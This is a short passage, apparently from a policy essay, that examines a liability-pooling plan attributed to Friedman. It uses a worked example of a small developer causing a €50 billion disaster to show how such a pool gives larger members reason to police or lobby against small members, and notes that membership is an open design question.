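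Friedman's plan has a similar difficulty. If a developer with assets of €60 million joined and caused a €50 billion disaster, the other members would owe more than €49.9 billion. They would have good reason to watch the small developer closely, but also to lobby for rules that would close it down. If small developers stayed outside the plan, their competitors would lose that reason to lobby against them, but the victims of their accidents would get almost nothing. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman lists membership among the plan's design questions.
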